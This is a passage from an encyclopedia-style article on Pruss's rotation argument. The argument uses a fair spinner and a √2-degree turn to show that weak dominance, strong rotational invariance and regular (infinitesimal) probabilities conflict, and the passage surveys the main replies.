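# Pruss's rotation argument against dominance reasoning about outcomes of probability zero

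## What does dominance say, and why do outcomes of probability zero make trouble for it?

Pruss's rotation argument, in decision theory and the philosophy of probability, concerns bets on a spinner that can stop at any point of a circle. The philosopher Alexander Pruss published it in 2013 in "Null Probability, Dominance and Rotation", a short article in the journal *Analysis*. Weak dominance is the principle that one bet is better than another if it never pays less and could pay more. A natural assumption about fairness is that giving a fair spinner a fixed extra turn after it stops makes no bet on it better or worse. Pruss described a bet for which the principle and the assumption cannot both be right. His case also counts against the view that every possible outcome has a probability above zero.

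### The fair spinner

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty using states, which are the ways things might turn out, and wagers, which are rules that assign a payoff to every state. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, a later paper on the same family of problems, Pruss also requires a wager's payoffs to stay within fixed limits. This excludes the St. Petersburg game and other puzzles that come from unlimited prizes. Strictly speaking, payoffs are amounts of utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it, but the examples here use dollars and treat every dollar as worth the same.

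The spinner is an idealisation. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, quote Barrett's description of a perfectly sharp, nearly frictionless pointer on a disk, which comes to rest at a random point of the circumference. Each point has an angle, from 0 up to but not including 360 degrees, and each angle is one state. The spinner is fair in that it favours no region over another of the same size.

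On the standard account, the probability that the spinner's pointer stops within a given arc is that arc's share of the circle, so it is 1/4 for an arc of 90 degrees and 1/360 for an arc of one degree. The single point at 90 degrees lies inside an arc of one degree, so its probability is at most 1/360. It also lies inside an arc of a thousandth of a degree, so its probability is at most 1/360,000, and the arc can be made as narrow as we like. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives the same argument for a dart and the vertical line down the middle of a dartboard. For any whole number n, a strip 1/n as wide as the board contains that line, so the chance of hitting the line is below 1/n for every n. Zero is the only non-negative real number that small, so the point and the line each have probability zero.

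Any countable set of points also has probability zero, even if it is infinite. A set is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. We can cover the first point on such a list with an arc of half a degree, the second with a quarter of a degree, the third with an eighth, and so on. The arcs add up to at most one degree, so the whole set has a probability of at most 1/360. Using shorter arcs makes this bound as close to zero as we like, so the probability is zero. The argument does not extend to the whole circle, because no list contains all of its points. Standard probability theory lets us add up probabilities along a list, but not over a collection too large to list, so a circle of probability 1 can consist entirely of points of probability 0.

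The pointer stops somewhere, and wherever it stops, an event of probability zero has happened. "Probability zero" therefore cannot mean "impossible". A null event is one that is possible but has probability zero, such as the pointer stopping at exactly 90 degrees. The standard theory also assigns probability zero to impossible events, such as the pointer stopping at two places at once. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, considers this a philosophical drawback of the theory, because an endless run of heads from a fair coin gets the same probability as the coin showing a square circle.

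Null events also arise outside thought experiments about spinners. Easwaran gives the example of a physical constant having a particular exact value. Measurement leaves a range of values open, and a scientist can divide that range into as many roughly equally likely intervals as she likes, so she cannot assign a positive real probability to any exact value in it.

### Three dominance principles

Dominance reasoning compares two wagers state by state. One wager *strictly* dominates another if it is better in every state. It *weakly* dominates the other if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It *almost strictly* dominates the other if it is at least as good in every state and better in every state outside an event of probability zero. The table shows a baseline wager on the spinner and three ways of improving on it.

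| Wager | Payoff at exactly 90° | Payoff at every other point | Strongest relation to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $0 | $1 | – |
| Sure dollar | $1 | $1 | weakly dominates it |
| Double payoff | $0 | $2 | almost strictly dominates it |
| Extra dollar | $1 | $2 | strictly dominates it |

Each relation has a corresponding principle, on which one should prefer the wager that dominates in that way. Strict dominance entails almost strict dominance, which entails weak dominance, so the weak principle settles the most choices and the strict principle the fewest. The weak principle ranks all three of the other wagers above the baseline. The almost strict principle ranks only the double payoff and the extra dollar above it, and the strict principle ranks only the extra dollar above it. A person can consistently accept the strict principle and doubt the weak one.

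Expected utility theory requires more information than dominance reasoning does. The expected utility of a wager is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability (or an integral, if there is a continuum of states). Calculating it requires probabilities for the relevant events, utilities whose differences are meaningful, and a wager regular enough to have an average. Weak and strict dominance require only knowing which of two payoffs is better in each state. The almost strict principle also uses probability, but only to identify the null events.

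Because strict dominance assumes so little, Pruss ranks it among the least controversial principles in decision theory, and philosophers use it against opponents who share few of their other assumptions. For instance, they have used it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. One well-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the player's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether dominance reasoning applies when choice and state are linked in this way. This difficulty doesn't arise with the spinner, because the choice of wager is unrelated to where the pointer stops.

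### A dollar at ninety degrees

The baseline and the sure dollar come from an example Pruss gave on his blog about a decade after the original article. The baseline pays a dollar unless the pointer stops at exactly 90 degrees, and the sure dollar pays a dollar whatever happens. By weak dominance, one should choose the sure dollar. But both wagers have an expected utility of $1, since the baseline's is 1 × $1 + 0 × $0. Anyone who ranks wagers by expected utility alone is therefore indifferent between them, and Pruss grants that this "doesn't seem crazy", since the pointer is almost sure to stop somewhere other than 90 degrees.

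Suppose that someone holds the baseline and can pay to exchange it for the sure dollar. Paying any amount, even a millionth of a cent, would leave her worse off in every state except one and would lower her expected utility. So if her preference for the sure dollar is rational, it can only break ties and cannot justify paying any real amount of money.

A defender of weak dominance can accept that. At equal prices, the baseline has no advantage to make up for its one bad state. Easwaran's view allows this position, since he holds that higher expected utility is enough to make one option better than another, but that other things may do so too. When two options have equal expected utility, one may be worse simply because it carries a possible loss and no possible gain. So weak dominance does not strictly require the stop at 90 degrees to have a positive probability.

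Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probability and utility from a person's preferences, leaves no such room. Savage counted an event as null when changing the payoffs on it never affects preference. The online essay *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* explains that his axioms imply that every single state is null, so an agent who satisfies them must be indifferent between the baseline and the sure dollar. Using an additional axiom of set theory, the essay also proves that in Savage's framework a wager can be better throughout an event of positive probability and still have no higher expected utility. That failure depends on Savage not requiring probabilities to add along an infinite list. With the standard length-based probabilities, the trouble is confined to null events, because if one wager almost strictly dominates another and both have an expected utility, the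 dominating wager's is higher.

### Regularity

A more direct way to defend the sure dollar is to deny that the stop at 90 degrees has probability zero. Regularity requires every possible event to have a probability greater than zero. Bottazzi and Katz count John Kemeny, Abner Shimony and Rudolf Carnap among its early advocates, and Brian Skyrms and David Lewis took it up in 1980.

Part of its appeal concerns learning. On the usual formula, the probability of A given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B. If B has probability zero, the formula divides by zero, so someone who sees the pointer stop at exactly 90 degrees has no rule for revising her beliefs. Lewis also complained that a person who starts by giving a proposition probability zero will stubbornly keep it there, whatever evidence of positive probability she later meets. Easwaran replies to both points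 that we can take conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper did, so that it has a value even when B has probability zero. Evidence of probability zero can then raise the probability of a proposition that started at zero.

Another argument, about betting, is closer to dominance reasoning. Someone who gives the stop at 90 degrees probability zero should, it seems, regard zero as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it happens. If she sells the bet at that price, she may lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book", after the Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The case matches the 90-degree example, because a person who has a sure dollar and sells this bet for nothing ends up with the baseline. Easwaran answers that probabilities determine which prices are favourable, but not how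 to judge a bet at exactly the break-even price. One may therefore turn down the free sale without giving the event a positive probability. Using the argument here is also somewhat circular, because it assumes that a bet one can lose and cannot win is a bad bet, an assumption that a person content with the baseline has already declined to make.

The simplest and probably deepest motive for regularity is that a stop at 90 degrees seems more likely than a contradiction, and one would like the probabilities to reflect that. Easwaran thinks this is too much to expect of probabilities, since the list of possible states already records the difference. His replies show that a rational person can do without regularity, but they leave open whether regularity is a mistake. Its defenders still have to say what the positive probability of a single point could be.

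It cannot be a real number, for the reasons given above. Hájek proved in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every assignment of probabilities gives many genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all. Most defenders of regularity have chosen infinitesimals.

An infinitesimal is a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities* recounts that for most of European history people thought the idea inconsistent, until Abraham Robinson gave it a sound basis in the 1960s. Robinson's proof starts with all the truths of ordinary arithmetic on the real numbers, then adds a new symbol c and the statements that c is greater than 0, less than 1, less than 1/2, less than 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true if c is some small enough real number, and by a theorem of logic there is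 then a number system in which all of them are true together. These "hyperreal" numbers include infinitely large whole numbers as well as infinitesimals. Bottazzi and Katz (2020) use them to model the spinner in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*. They begin with 2n evenly spaced stopping points, each with probability 1/(2n). If n is 180, for example, there is one point per degree, with probability 1/360. Then they let n be infinitely large. Each point now has an infinitesimal probability, while the probability of any ordinary arc differs from its share of the circumference by at most an infinitesimal.

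Given regularity, the case for weak dominance is short. Let the stop at 90 degrees have the infinitesimal probability ε. The baseline then has an expected utility of 1 − ε dollars and the sure dollar has 1, so the sure dollar is better by ε. The same reasoning covers any wager that is never worse than another and is better in some state s. Its expected utility is higher by at least the probability of s times the gain in s, which is positive by regularity. The advantage is also the right size, since ε is smaller than any positive real sum of money and nobody should pay such a sum for the exchange.

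One can also make the argument without numbers. In *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, Goodsell and Nebel defend a cautious dominance principle. It applies when one option is better than another throughout some event and equal to it elsewhere, and the event is more likely than an impossibility. If regularity holds, every possible event meets this last condition, so the cautious principle becomes weak dominance.

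### Strong invariance

Finally, Pruss's argument uses the symmetry of the spinner. Given any wager W and a fixed angle r, suppose that after the pointer stops, someone turns it a further r degrees and pays out according to its new position. This is itself a wager on where the pointer first stopped, called the rotated wager. If the pointer first stops at s, the rotated wager pays whatever W pays at s + r, with angles starting again from zero at 360 degrees. Strong invariance requires indifference between any wager and its rotated version.

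Suppose that W pays a dollar if the pointer stops between 0 and 90 degrees, and that r is 30. The rotated wager then pays if the pointer first stops on the arc from 330 degrees through zero to 60. Each wager pays on a quarter of the circle. The extra turn gives no information about the spin, and it moves every possible stopping point to another that is just as likely. Pruss makes the same point by saying that the two wagers differ only in where zero degrees is marked on the circle. If the spinner is uniform, it is hard to see why anyone should pay to move the mark.

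Goodsell and Nebel discuss the corresponding idea for a device that sends a particle to a random point of a sphere. What they call Symmetry is the claim that a set of points and any rotation of it are equally likely landing places. Symmetric Value is the claim that no prospect, their word for a wager, is better than a rotated version of itself. They think it would be bizarre to call the device perfectly fair in the first sense and still hold that a prize on one set of points is worth more than the same prize on a rotation of that set, although in the end they reject both principles. (A milder requirement, weak invariance, is only that rotating two wagers alike should not change their ranking.)

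Strong invariance covers every wager, including those that pay only on null events. It therefore requires a wager that pays a dollar for a stop at exactly 90 degrees to be worth as much as one that pays a dollar for a stop at exactly 60. Someone who ignores null events accepts this because she thinks both wagers are worthless. Someone who accepts regularity and gives every point the same infinitesimal probability also values them equally. Dominance ranks neither wager above the other, because each is better in one state. Dominance and strong invariance can conflict only if rotating some wager produces one that is nowhere worse than the original and somewhere better, and Pruss found a wager of that kind.

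## How does the rotation case work?

The wager began as a game on Pruss's blog in March 2013, a few months before the *Analysis* article. In *A fun game-theoretic paradox*, Pruss (2013) imagines two people, Fred and Sally, playing it repeatedly. Fred spins a fair spinner on a board marked counterclockwise in degrees, and Sally's payoff depends only on the exact point where the pointer ends up. Each time the pointer stops, before Sally can see where, Fred offers to turn it a further √2 degrees counterclockwise. She isn't superstitious and hasn't peeked, but she always accepts, and she says the payoff rule is her reason. The puzzle is how any rule could give her a reason to accept when the pointer's position was already uniformly random before Fred turned it.

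In the blog post, Sally plays for an infinite prize. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss restates the 2013 argument with a one-dollar prize, which makes it easier to follow.

### The winning points

Let r be √2 degrees. The prize set A consists of the points at r, 2r, 3r and so on without end. The wager W pays Sally a dollar if the pointer stops in A and nothing otherwise.

The first few points of A lie at about 1.41, 2.83, 4.24 and 5.66 degrees. The 254th is at 359.21, just short of a full circle. The next, 255r, is about 360.62 degrees, which puts it at 0.62, so the sequence passes zero without landing on it. Later points come closer to zero, with 509r about 0.17 of a degree short of two full turns and 2291r less than 0.04 short of nine.

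But it never lands on zero. If nr were k full turns, for whole numbers n and k, then n√2 would equal 360k, and √2 would equal 360k/n. That is impossible because √2 is irrational, meaning it is not a ratio of whole numbers. No point of A comes up twice, for the same reason. If mr and nr were the same point, their difference would be a whole number of full turns.

Now suppose Sally accepts the extra turn. If the first stop is s, she wins the rotated wager when s + r is one of r, 2r, 3r and so on, so she wins when s is one of 0, r, 2r and so on. She therefore wins at every point in A and also at 0.

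| Pointer first stops at | W pays | Position after the turn | Rotated wager pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | $0 | r | $1 |
| r | $1 | 2r | $1 |
| 2r | $1 | 3r | $1 |
| 90° | $0 | 90° + r | $0 |
| 360° − r | $0 | 0° | $0 |

The turn moves each winning point to the next winning point, so accepting it never turns a win into a loss for Sally. It also moves 0 to r, which changes a loss at 0 into a win. No loss elsewhere balances this gain, because A has no last point for the turn to move out of the set.

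So the rotated wager pays at least as much as W in every state and more in one. By weak dominance, Sally should prefer it to W. By strong invariance, she should be indifferent between them. She cannot do both, so at least one of the two principles is false. The proof uses no probabilities and does not assume that Sally can rank every pair of wagers. It requires only that she would rather have a dollar than nothing. Nor is there anything obscure about A, since a simple rule generates its points one by one. (The wager Pruss later found that gains in *every* state has no such explicit rule.)

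### Why the angle must be irrational and the list endless

Suppose that only the first thousand points won. The turn would still carry 0 onto r, but it would also carry 1000r onto 1001r, which would not win, so Sally would gain one winning stop and lose another. With any finite set of winning points, the rotated wager cannot win on all the original points and one more, because a rotation doesn't change the number of points in a set.

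A rational angle fails for a different reason. If r were 1.5 degrees, then 240r would be exactly 360, so the point 0 would already belong to A. The set would have just 240 points, and the turn would only rearrange them. Choosing another payoff rule wouldn't help, because no wager is weakly dominated by its own rotation through a rational angle. As Pruss notes, if r is p/q degrees for whole numbers p and q, then 360q turns bring every point back to where it started. If no turn ever lowered the payoff, then no turn could raise it either, because the payoff must return to its starting value at the end of the cycle.

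The case is therefore very sensitive to the exact angle. If Fred turned the pointer by 1.414 degrees instead of √2, about 0.0002 degrees less, the sequence would return to zero after 180,000 steps and Sally would have no reason to accept. Nobody could build a device precise enough to distinguish the two angles, so the argument depends on taking the idealised spinner seriously.

With the irrational angle, turning the pointer by larger multiples of r is better still. If Fred offers a turn of 2r, Sally wins from every point of A, from 0 and from 360° − r, which is about 358.59 degrees. A turn of 3r adds the point at about 357.17 degrees. Each further step adds one winning point and removes none, so each of these wagers weakly dominates all the earlier ones, and there is no best turn for Sally to request. A clockwise turn of r would hurt her, since she would no longer win after a first stop at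 r. Under strong invariance, all of these wagers are equally good. They also have equal expected utility, because every winning set is countable and so Sally's probability of winning is always zero.

### A dollar or an infinite prize

A critic can answer the dollar version in the same way as the choice between the baseline and the sure dollar, by saying that a person who ignores null events will not care about the extra turn. Pruss later called the rotation example not "particularly impressive" for this reason. An example from Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard decision theory corrected*, supports dominance reasoning. Suppose there are infinitely many equally probable states and someone wins a million dollars if any of a thousand of them occurs. The expected value is zero, the same as for winning nothing. Yet the chance at a million dominates winning nothing, and Vallentyne thinks it is surely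 more desirable.

Raising the prize from a dollar to a million does not change the expected utility, because zero times any finite amount is zero. In the blog post, Sally's prize is infinite (perhaps she goes to heaven). Pruss credits the philosopher Alan Hájek with the idea of using an infinite payoff to make outcomes of probability zero matter.

Calculating expected utility then requires multiplying zero by infinity, which ordinary arithmetic leaves undefined because the result depends on how fast the prize grows as its probability shrinks. If a prize of n has probability 1/n, then as n grows, the prize goes to infinity and the probability goes to zero, but their product stays at 1. If the prize is n² instead, the product grows without limit, and if it is the square root of n, the product shrinks to zero. In integration, mathematicians usually treat zero times infinity as zero. Under that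 convention Sally's two wagers tie again, and without it neither has an expected utility. Dominance reasoning avoids the multiplication by comparing the wagers state by state, and accepting the turn leaves Sally no worse off in any state and gains her heaven in one.

The dollar version uses only small, finite payoffs, but it assumes weak dominance in full generality, even when only a dollar on a null event is at stake. The infinite version assumes the principle only where the possible gain is infinite, so it also applies to someone who ignores null events when the stakes are finite. But it also assumes that infinite utilities make sense and that strong invariance holds for wagers that pay them. A decision theorist who requires payoffs to stay within fixed limits, as Pruss does in his later paper, can't use the infinite version.

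In the post, Pruss thought that dominance gave Sally a good reason to accept. In a comment below it, he suggested instead that the case was a counterexample to dominance. According to a second comment, *Analysis* had accepted a paper that used the case against both dominance and regularity.

### The same sets and regularity

The argument against regularity needs no prizes. Let A₀ be the set A together with the point 0. The pointer stops in A₀ if it stops in A or at 0, and it cannot do both, so the probabilities add:

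P(A₀) = P(A) + P(0)

Rotating A₀ by r gives A. If rotating a set never changes its probability, then P(A₀) = P(A), so P(0) = 0. The same argument works for any other starting point, so every point has probability zero and regularity fails.

Assigning each point an infinitesimal probability avoids the usual proof that a point has probability zero, but not this one. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, points out that the hyperreal numbers obey the same algebra as the reals. If each point had the infinitesimal probability ε, then A₀ would be more probable than A by exactly ε. Rotational symmetry requires the two probabilities to be equal, not just infinitely close.

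The argument works without most of ordinary addition, as Pruss (2020) shows in *Regularity and rotational invariance*. His probabilities need not be numbers of any kind. Besides rotational symmetry, he assumes that adding the same set to two equally probable sets that don't overlap it leaves them equally probable, and that two sets are equally probable exactly when their complements are. Let R be everything on the circle outside A₀. By symmetry A and A₀ are equally probable, so they remain so when we add R to each. Adding R to A₀ gives the whole circle, and adding it to A gives the whole circle except the point 0. The complements of these two results are then equally probable too, so a stop at 0 is exactly as probable as an impossible event.

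In a blog post that August, Pruss (2013) had also applied the set to comparative probability, which only ranks events as more, less or equally likely. He assumed a milder symmetry, on which reflecting two sets in the same line never changes their ranking. If the ranking covers every pair of sets, then either a set or its mirror image is no likelier than the other. Reflecting both swaps them, so each is no likelier than the other, and the two are equally likely. Any rotation amounts to two reflections, so a set and its rotations are equally likely too, and A₀ again poses a problem for regularity. Pruss concluded that we must reject either regularity or the assumption that all events are comparable, and he suspected that we should reject both.

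The construction is much older than these posts. Parker traces it to a 1969 paper by the mathematicians Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg, whose main result was favourable to infinitesimals. Pruss (2012) summarises that result for a dart thrown at a line segment from 0 to 1, where a shift past one end re-enters at the other. Every set of points can be given a hyperreal probability so that probabilities add over finitely many non-overlapping sets, each single point gets an infinitesimal, and shifting a set changes its probability by at most an infinitesimal. The shift invariance they claim is only "almost" complete, since shifting a set like A₀ does change its probability.

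Barrett (2010), in *The Possibility of Infinitesimal Chances*, adapted one of their examples to the fair spinner and tentatively concluded that no regular model of it is adequate. Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, used a dartboard. He took the line from the centre to the right-hand edge and rotated it repeatedly by one radian (about 57.3 degrees), which never returns it to its starting position. Rotating the whole set of resulting spokes by one more radian removes the first spoke and leaves the rest, so regularity makes the original set more probable than the rotated one. Parker objects that, however wild the throw, the dart would have to be more likely to hit one of two sets that differ only by a rotation.

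A defender of regularity may find this natural, since the favoured set contains everything in the other and more. Both Barrett and *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* answer that reply with sets that don't overlap. On the spinner, let B be the set A moved on by one degree, with points at 1° + r, 1° + 2r and so on. B shares no point with A₀, because a shared point would again make √2 a ratio of whole numbers, or else make one degree a whole number of full turns. But B is a rotation of both A and A₀. Regularity gives A and A₀ different probabilities, so B must differ in probability from at least one of them, even though it overlaps neither. Someone who learned only that the pointer had stopped either in B or in the set whose probability differs from B's could not give each a probability of exactly one half.

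This does not prove that a regular probability is incoherent. Parker claims only that a perfectly symmetric dart throw seems possible and that regularity would rule it out, not that real throws are perfectly symmetric. Some defenders of infinitesimals accept this consequence. Bottazzi and Katz report the view that symmetry under every real rotation is not essential to the spinner.

In 2013, Pruss applied these sets to preferences. The earlier arguments concern only probability, so a person could accept them, give up regularity and still keep weak dominance as a tie-breaker, as Easwaran's view allows. Giving up regularity does not help with Fred's offer, because even if A and A₀ both have probability zero, weak dominance requires Sally to prefer a dollar on A₀ to a dollar on A, and therefore to want the extra turn.

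## Which premise of the rotation case should be given up?

Sally gives up weak dominance if she rejects Fred's offer as pointless, and strong invariance if she accepts it as an improvement. Philosophers have defended both answers. Some of those who would accept the offer deny that a spinner can be symmetric under every rotation, while others grant the symmetry but think it supports only weak invariance.

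### Ignoring null events

Someone who ignores null events will not care about the extra turn when the prize is a dollar. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss writes that this position "does not seem particularly costly", whether the probability of a first stop at 0 is zero or infinitesimal. A person who ranks wagers by expected utility loses very little by it, since she gives up only the verdicts of weak dominance that depend on null events. Turning a wager changes where it pays, but not the probability of any payoff, so strong invariance holds wherever there are expected utilities to compare. Almost strict dominance also holds in those cases.

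The position is harder to accept when a bet pays *only* on null events. In a 2018 article, Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Wenmackers consider a lottery that draws a real number at random. Someone who ignores null events must be indifferent between owning every rational-numbered ticket and owning no ticket, and they think this indifference is wrong. The equivalent bet on the spinner pays a prize if it stops at a rational number of degrees. Every arc contains such points, however narrow it is, but they form a countable set, so their total probability is zero and the bet's expected value is zero.

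Ignoring null events is even harder to defend when the prize is infinite, as Sally's is. A person who ignores them has to say that both the extra turn and the whole game are worth nothing to her, since a chance of heaven on A is then no better than no chance. Pruss (2013) grants that Sally is all but certain to win nothing, but replies that "infinite utilities call for desperate measures" and that she gives up nothing by accepting the turn. He also has the games start at fixed times, so that waiting for the turn is not a drawback. Mathematicians adopted the convention that zero times infinity is zero because it makes integrals behave well, so it is weak support for turning down a chance of heaven that requires no sacrifice.

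One might therefore compare options by expected utility first and break ties some other way. Easwaran describes two ways of ranking events that could serve as the tie-breaker. One ranks an event above another if the first has a higher probability or contains everything in the second and more. A₀ contains all of A plus the point 0, so a stop in A₀ ranks above a stop in A, and Sally should accept the turn. For bets with a single prize, this tie-breaker is the same as weak dominance, so it conflicts with strong invariance as before.

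Sally also can't be indifferent between every two bets that set inclusion leaves unranked. The set B, which is A rotated by one degree, neither contains nor lies inside A or A₀, so set inclusion doesn't rank it against either. If she judged B exactly as good as each of them, she would rate A equal to B and B equal to A₀ while preferring A₀ to A. So she has to say that some bets are incomparable, and Easwaran accepts that his ordering leaves some pairs unranked.

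His other suggestion is to compare two events by their probabilities conditional on at least one of them happening. A stop at 90 degrees then ranks above an impossible event, because given a stop at 90 degrees, the first has probability 1 and the second 0. For Sally's two sets, the condition is a stop somewhere in A₀, which leaves infinitely many places the pointer might be. If these are equally likely, each has conditional probability zero, because infinitely many equal positive real numbers would add up to more than 1. A stop in A then has conditional probability 1, the same as a stop in A₀, so the two remain tied. With this tie-breaker, Sally can prefer playing for heaven to not playing and still see no point in the extra turn.

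This seems the best version of the reply, because it gives some weight to null events without favouring one position of the zero mark over another. A defender of dominance can still repeat her complaint that, even if Sally learned that the pointer had stopped in A₀, it might be at 0, and then the turn would determine whether she gets heaven or nothing. This complaint is easy to dismiss when the prize is a dollar.

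### Denying that every rotation is a symmetry

A defender of regularity has to tell Sally to accept the turn, since it raises her probability of winning by ε, the infinitesimal probability of a single point. If heaven is worth some infinite hyperreal number H, the turn adds εH to her expected utility. Depending on the size of H, this gain can be infinitesimal, finite but not infinitesimal, or infinite, so Sally might have reason to pay real money to move the zero mark on a fair spinner. To avoid calling that payment irrational, the defender must say that a turn of √2 degrees is not really a symmetry of the spinner.

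Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers eventually say so, but first they argue that the symmetry arguments against infinitesimals involve a confusion between two models. They develop this objection in response to Timothy Williamson's 2007 argument about coins. Pruss (2013), in *Popper functions and infinite sequences*, calls Williamson's argument "lovely".

Williamson imagines someone tossing a fair coin once a second for ever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first does. The first toss is independent of the rest and lands heads with probability 1/2, so x = y/2. But the tosses after the first are also an endless run of fair tosses, which differs from the whole run only in starting one second later. The two runs should therefore have the same probability of being all heads, so y = x. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is x = 0, in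 the hyperreals as well as the reals. An endless run of heads is possible but has probability zero, so regularity fails.

The step most open to dispute is y = x. Parker supports it with two premises, that the laws of physics are the same at all places and times, and that the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on the local circumstances. If both premises are true, two events that differ only in when they happen have the same chance. Anyone who wants x to be infinitesimal has to reject one of the premises.

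Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers reply that a probability makes sense only within a model, and that a model of endless tosses must specify where the count begins. If it begins with the first toss, the full run of heads gets some infinitesimal probability x and the run from the second toss gets 2x. If it begins with the second toss, the run from the second toss gets x. Neither model contains a contradiction. They argue that Williamson gets one by equating the x from one model with the x from the other, as if both belonged to the same model.

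Parker answers that Williamson's reason for y = x is that the two runs are physically alike, which doesn't depend on where the count begins. Any accurate model must therefore give them equal probabilities. A model that gives one run twice the probability of the other is inaccurate, even if a different model would assign x to the later run.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers treat the circle more briefly, saying only that their diagnosis has the same structure. Parker works out that the circle argument would then have to rest on two labellings of the points, and on confusing the probability of A₀ under one with the probability of A under the other. But the argument has a single labelling, in which each set of points stands for the event that the pointer stops in it. It also has a single probability function, which is explicitly assumed to be unchanged by rotation. It follows immediately that A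 and A₀ are equally probable, and the only way to resist this conclusion is to deny that any spinner could have such a distribution.

Later in the same article, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers acknowledge that their theory gives up invariance under rotation. They argue that two of our intuitions about size conflict for infinite sets, though never for finite ones, so we have to choose between them. The whole numbers from 2 upwards seem fewer than those from 1 upwards because 1 is missing, but they also seem just as many because they are the whole numbers from 1 upwards with 1 added to each. In the same way, A is both A₀ without the point 0 and A₀ turned by r. They choose the principle that a whole is always more probable than a part, because they want probabilities to be as fine-grained as possible. They add that we can't count sets as equally probable whenever their members pair off one to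 one, since half of a line segment would then be as probable as the whole segment.

Two sets are not always equally probable when their points can be paired one to one, since stretching half of an interval pairs its points with those of the whole. But a rotation preserves every distance, so one can reject the general rule about pairing and still think that rotated sets are equally probable.

Colin Howson had a different objection to Williamson, based on the usual mathematical model, in which an event is a set of complete sequences of heads and tails. "Every toss lands heads" is then a set with one member, while "every toss from the second onwards lands heads" has two, because the first toss could be tails. Sets of different sizes cannot have the same structure, so Howson denied that the events are alike in the way Williamson needs. Parker replies that Williamson was comparing physical runs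 of tosses, not the sets that represent them. Howson (2019) returned to the dispute in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, subtitled "refuted prior to publication". His objection does not apply to the circle, where the two sets do match because a rotation carries A₀ exactly onto A. The rotation argument also assumes rotational symmetry directly instead of inferring it from a likeness between events.

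Parker admits that assuming symmetry directly also has a disadvantage. Williamson can appeal to the principle that physical laws don't change over time, but no comparable principle guarantees that any spin is perfectly symmetric. A committed defender of regularity can say that the true chances always depart from symmetry by infinitesimal amounts, and no record of actual spins could show that she was wrong. But this reply is awkward for Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, who want a theory that covers every conceptually possible chance process, including a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Parker thinks a perfectly symmetric dart throw is at least as conceivable as that lottery.

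Bottazzi and Katz question whether full symmetry was part of the physical process. In their view, a circle with one stopping point for every real number is already a mathematical model of the spinner, and other models are legitimate. Their model has an infinite number of evenly spaced stopping points. If that number is a multiple of every ordinary whole number, a turn through any rational number of degrees moves the pointer a whole number of steps and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a turn of √2 degrees moves it to a place between two stopping points. They also show that a regular model can respect *every* rotation exactly for bets on ordinary arcs, if each arc includes its starting point and not its end. The result extends to larger families of sets, as long as every non-empty set in them has a positive length. That condition excludes A, and Bottazzi and Katz grant that one may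 see this as a weakness.

A regular spinner can therefore keep much of its symmetry, but only where symmetry does not conflict with weak dominance. A turn of 1.5 degrees makes no difference to any bet, but a turn of √2 degrees improves some bets. In a passage quoted by Bottazzi and Katz, Pruss complains that regular probabilities make us abandon symmetry in some cases and not in others "in ways that seem intuitively ad hoc". He suggests that it may be better to keep classical probability, which respects every rotation but gives up regularity and leaves some sets without a probability.

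Bottazzi and Katz respond that symmetry doesn't single out the classical model either. Given the usual axioms of set theory, one can extend length-based probability to further sets in many ways that all leave it unchanged by rotation. This is a fair answer to critics who call infinitesimal models arbitrary because there are so many of them, but it doesn't explain why a rotation of √2 degrees should affect a fair spinner's probabilities differently from a rotation of 1.5 degrees.

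### Asking only for weak invariance

Sally can also accept the turn without believing in infinitesimal probabilities. She needs to replace strong invariance with weak invariance, the principle that turning two wagers by the same angle never changes their ranking.

A simple ranking satisfies both weak dominance and weak invariance. It counts one wager as at least as good as another exactly when the first pays at least as much in every state. One wager is then strictly better than another exactly when it weakly dominates the other, so the ranking satisfies weak dominance. Rotating both wagers by the same angle moves each pair of payoffs together to a new state. If one wager paid at least as much as the other in every state before the rotation, it still does afterwards, so the ranking also satisfies weak invariance.

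By itself, this ranking leaves many choices undecided. For example, it does not rank a gamble that pays a dollar on one half of the circle above one that pays a dollar on a small arc in the other half. But Sally can compare expected utilities first and use dominance only to break ties. Rotation doesn't change expected utilities, so weak invariance still holds.

Pruss objects that weak invariance leaves out the intuition that made the case puzzling. Fred is offering to turn Sally's only wager, not two wagers, and the question is whether turning it could make it better. If turning a wager makes no difference, then turning just one of two wagers should leave their ranking unchanged. Two copies of the same wager are equally good, so they must still be equally good after one is turned, which is strong invariance again.

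Sally could answer that the intuition is about probability. Her probability of winning is zero with or without the turn, and she accepts the turn only because it adds one more way to win. This answer rejects strong invariance, as Goodsell and Nebel do. But she would still have to care where the zero mark is on a spinner she knows to be fair.

Pruss's other objection concerns complete rankings, in which any two wagers are either equally good or one is better than the other. Rotations alone cause no difficulty. Turning by one angle and then another gives the same result in either order, and a theorem Pruss proved therefore implies that the dominance ranking can be extended to a complete one that is still weakly invariant under rotation. But a fair spinner also has mirror symmetry, so whether the degrees run clockwise or counterclockwise should matter no more than where they start.

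Two mirror images of A show the problem. Reflecting the circle in the line through 0 sends a point at angle s to −s, so it sends A to the set M of points −r, −2r, −3r and so on. Reflecting the circle instead in the line through r/2, at about 0.71 degrees, sends s to r − s, so it sends A to M together with the point 0.

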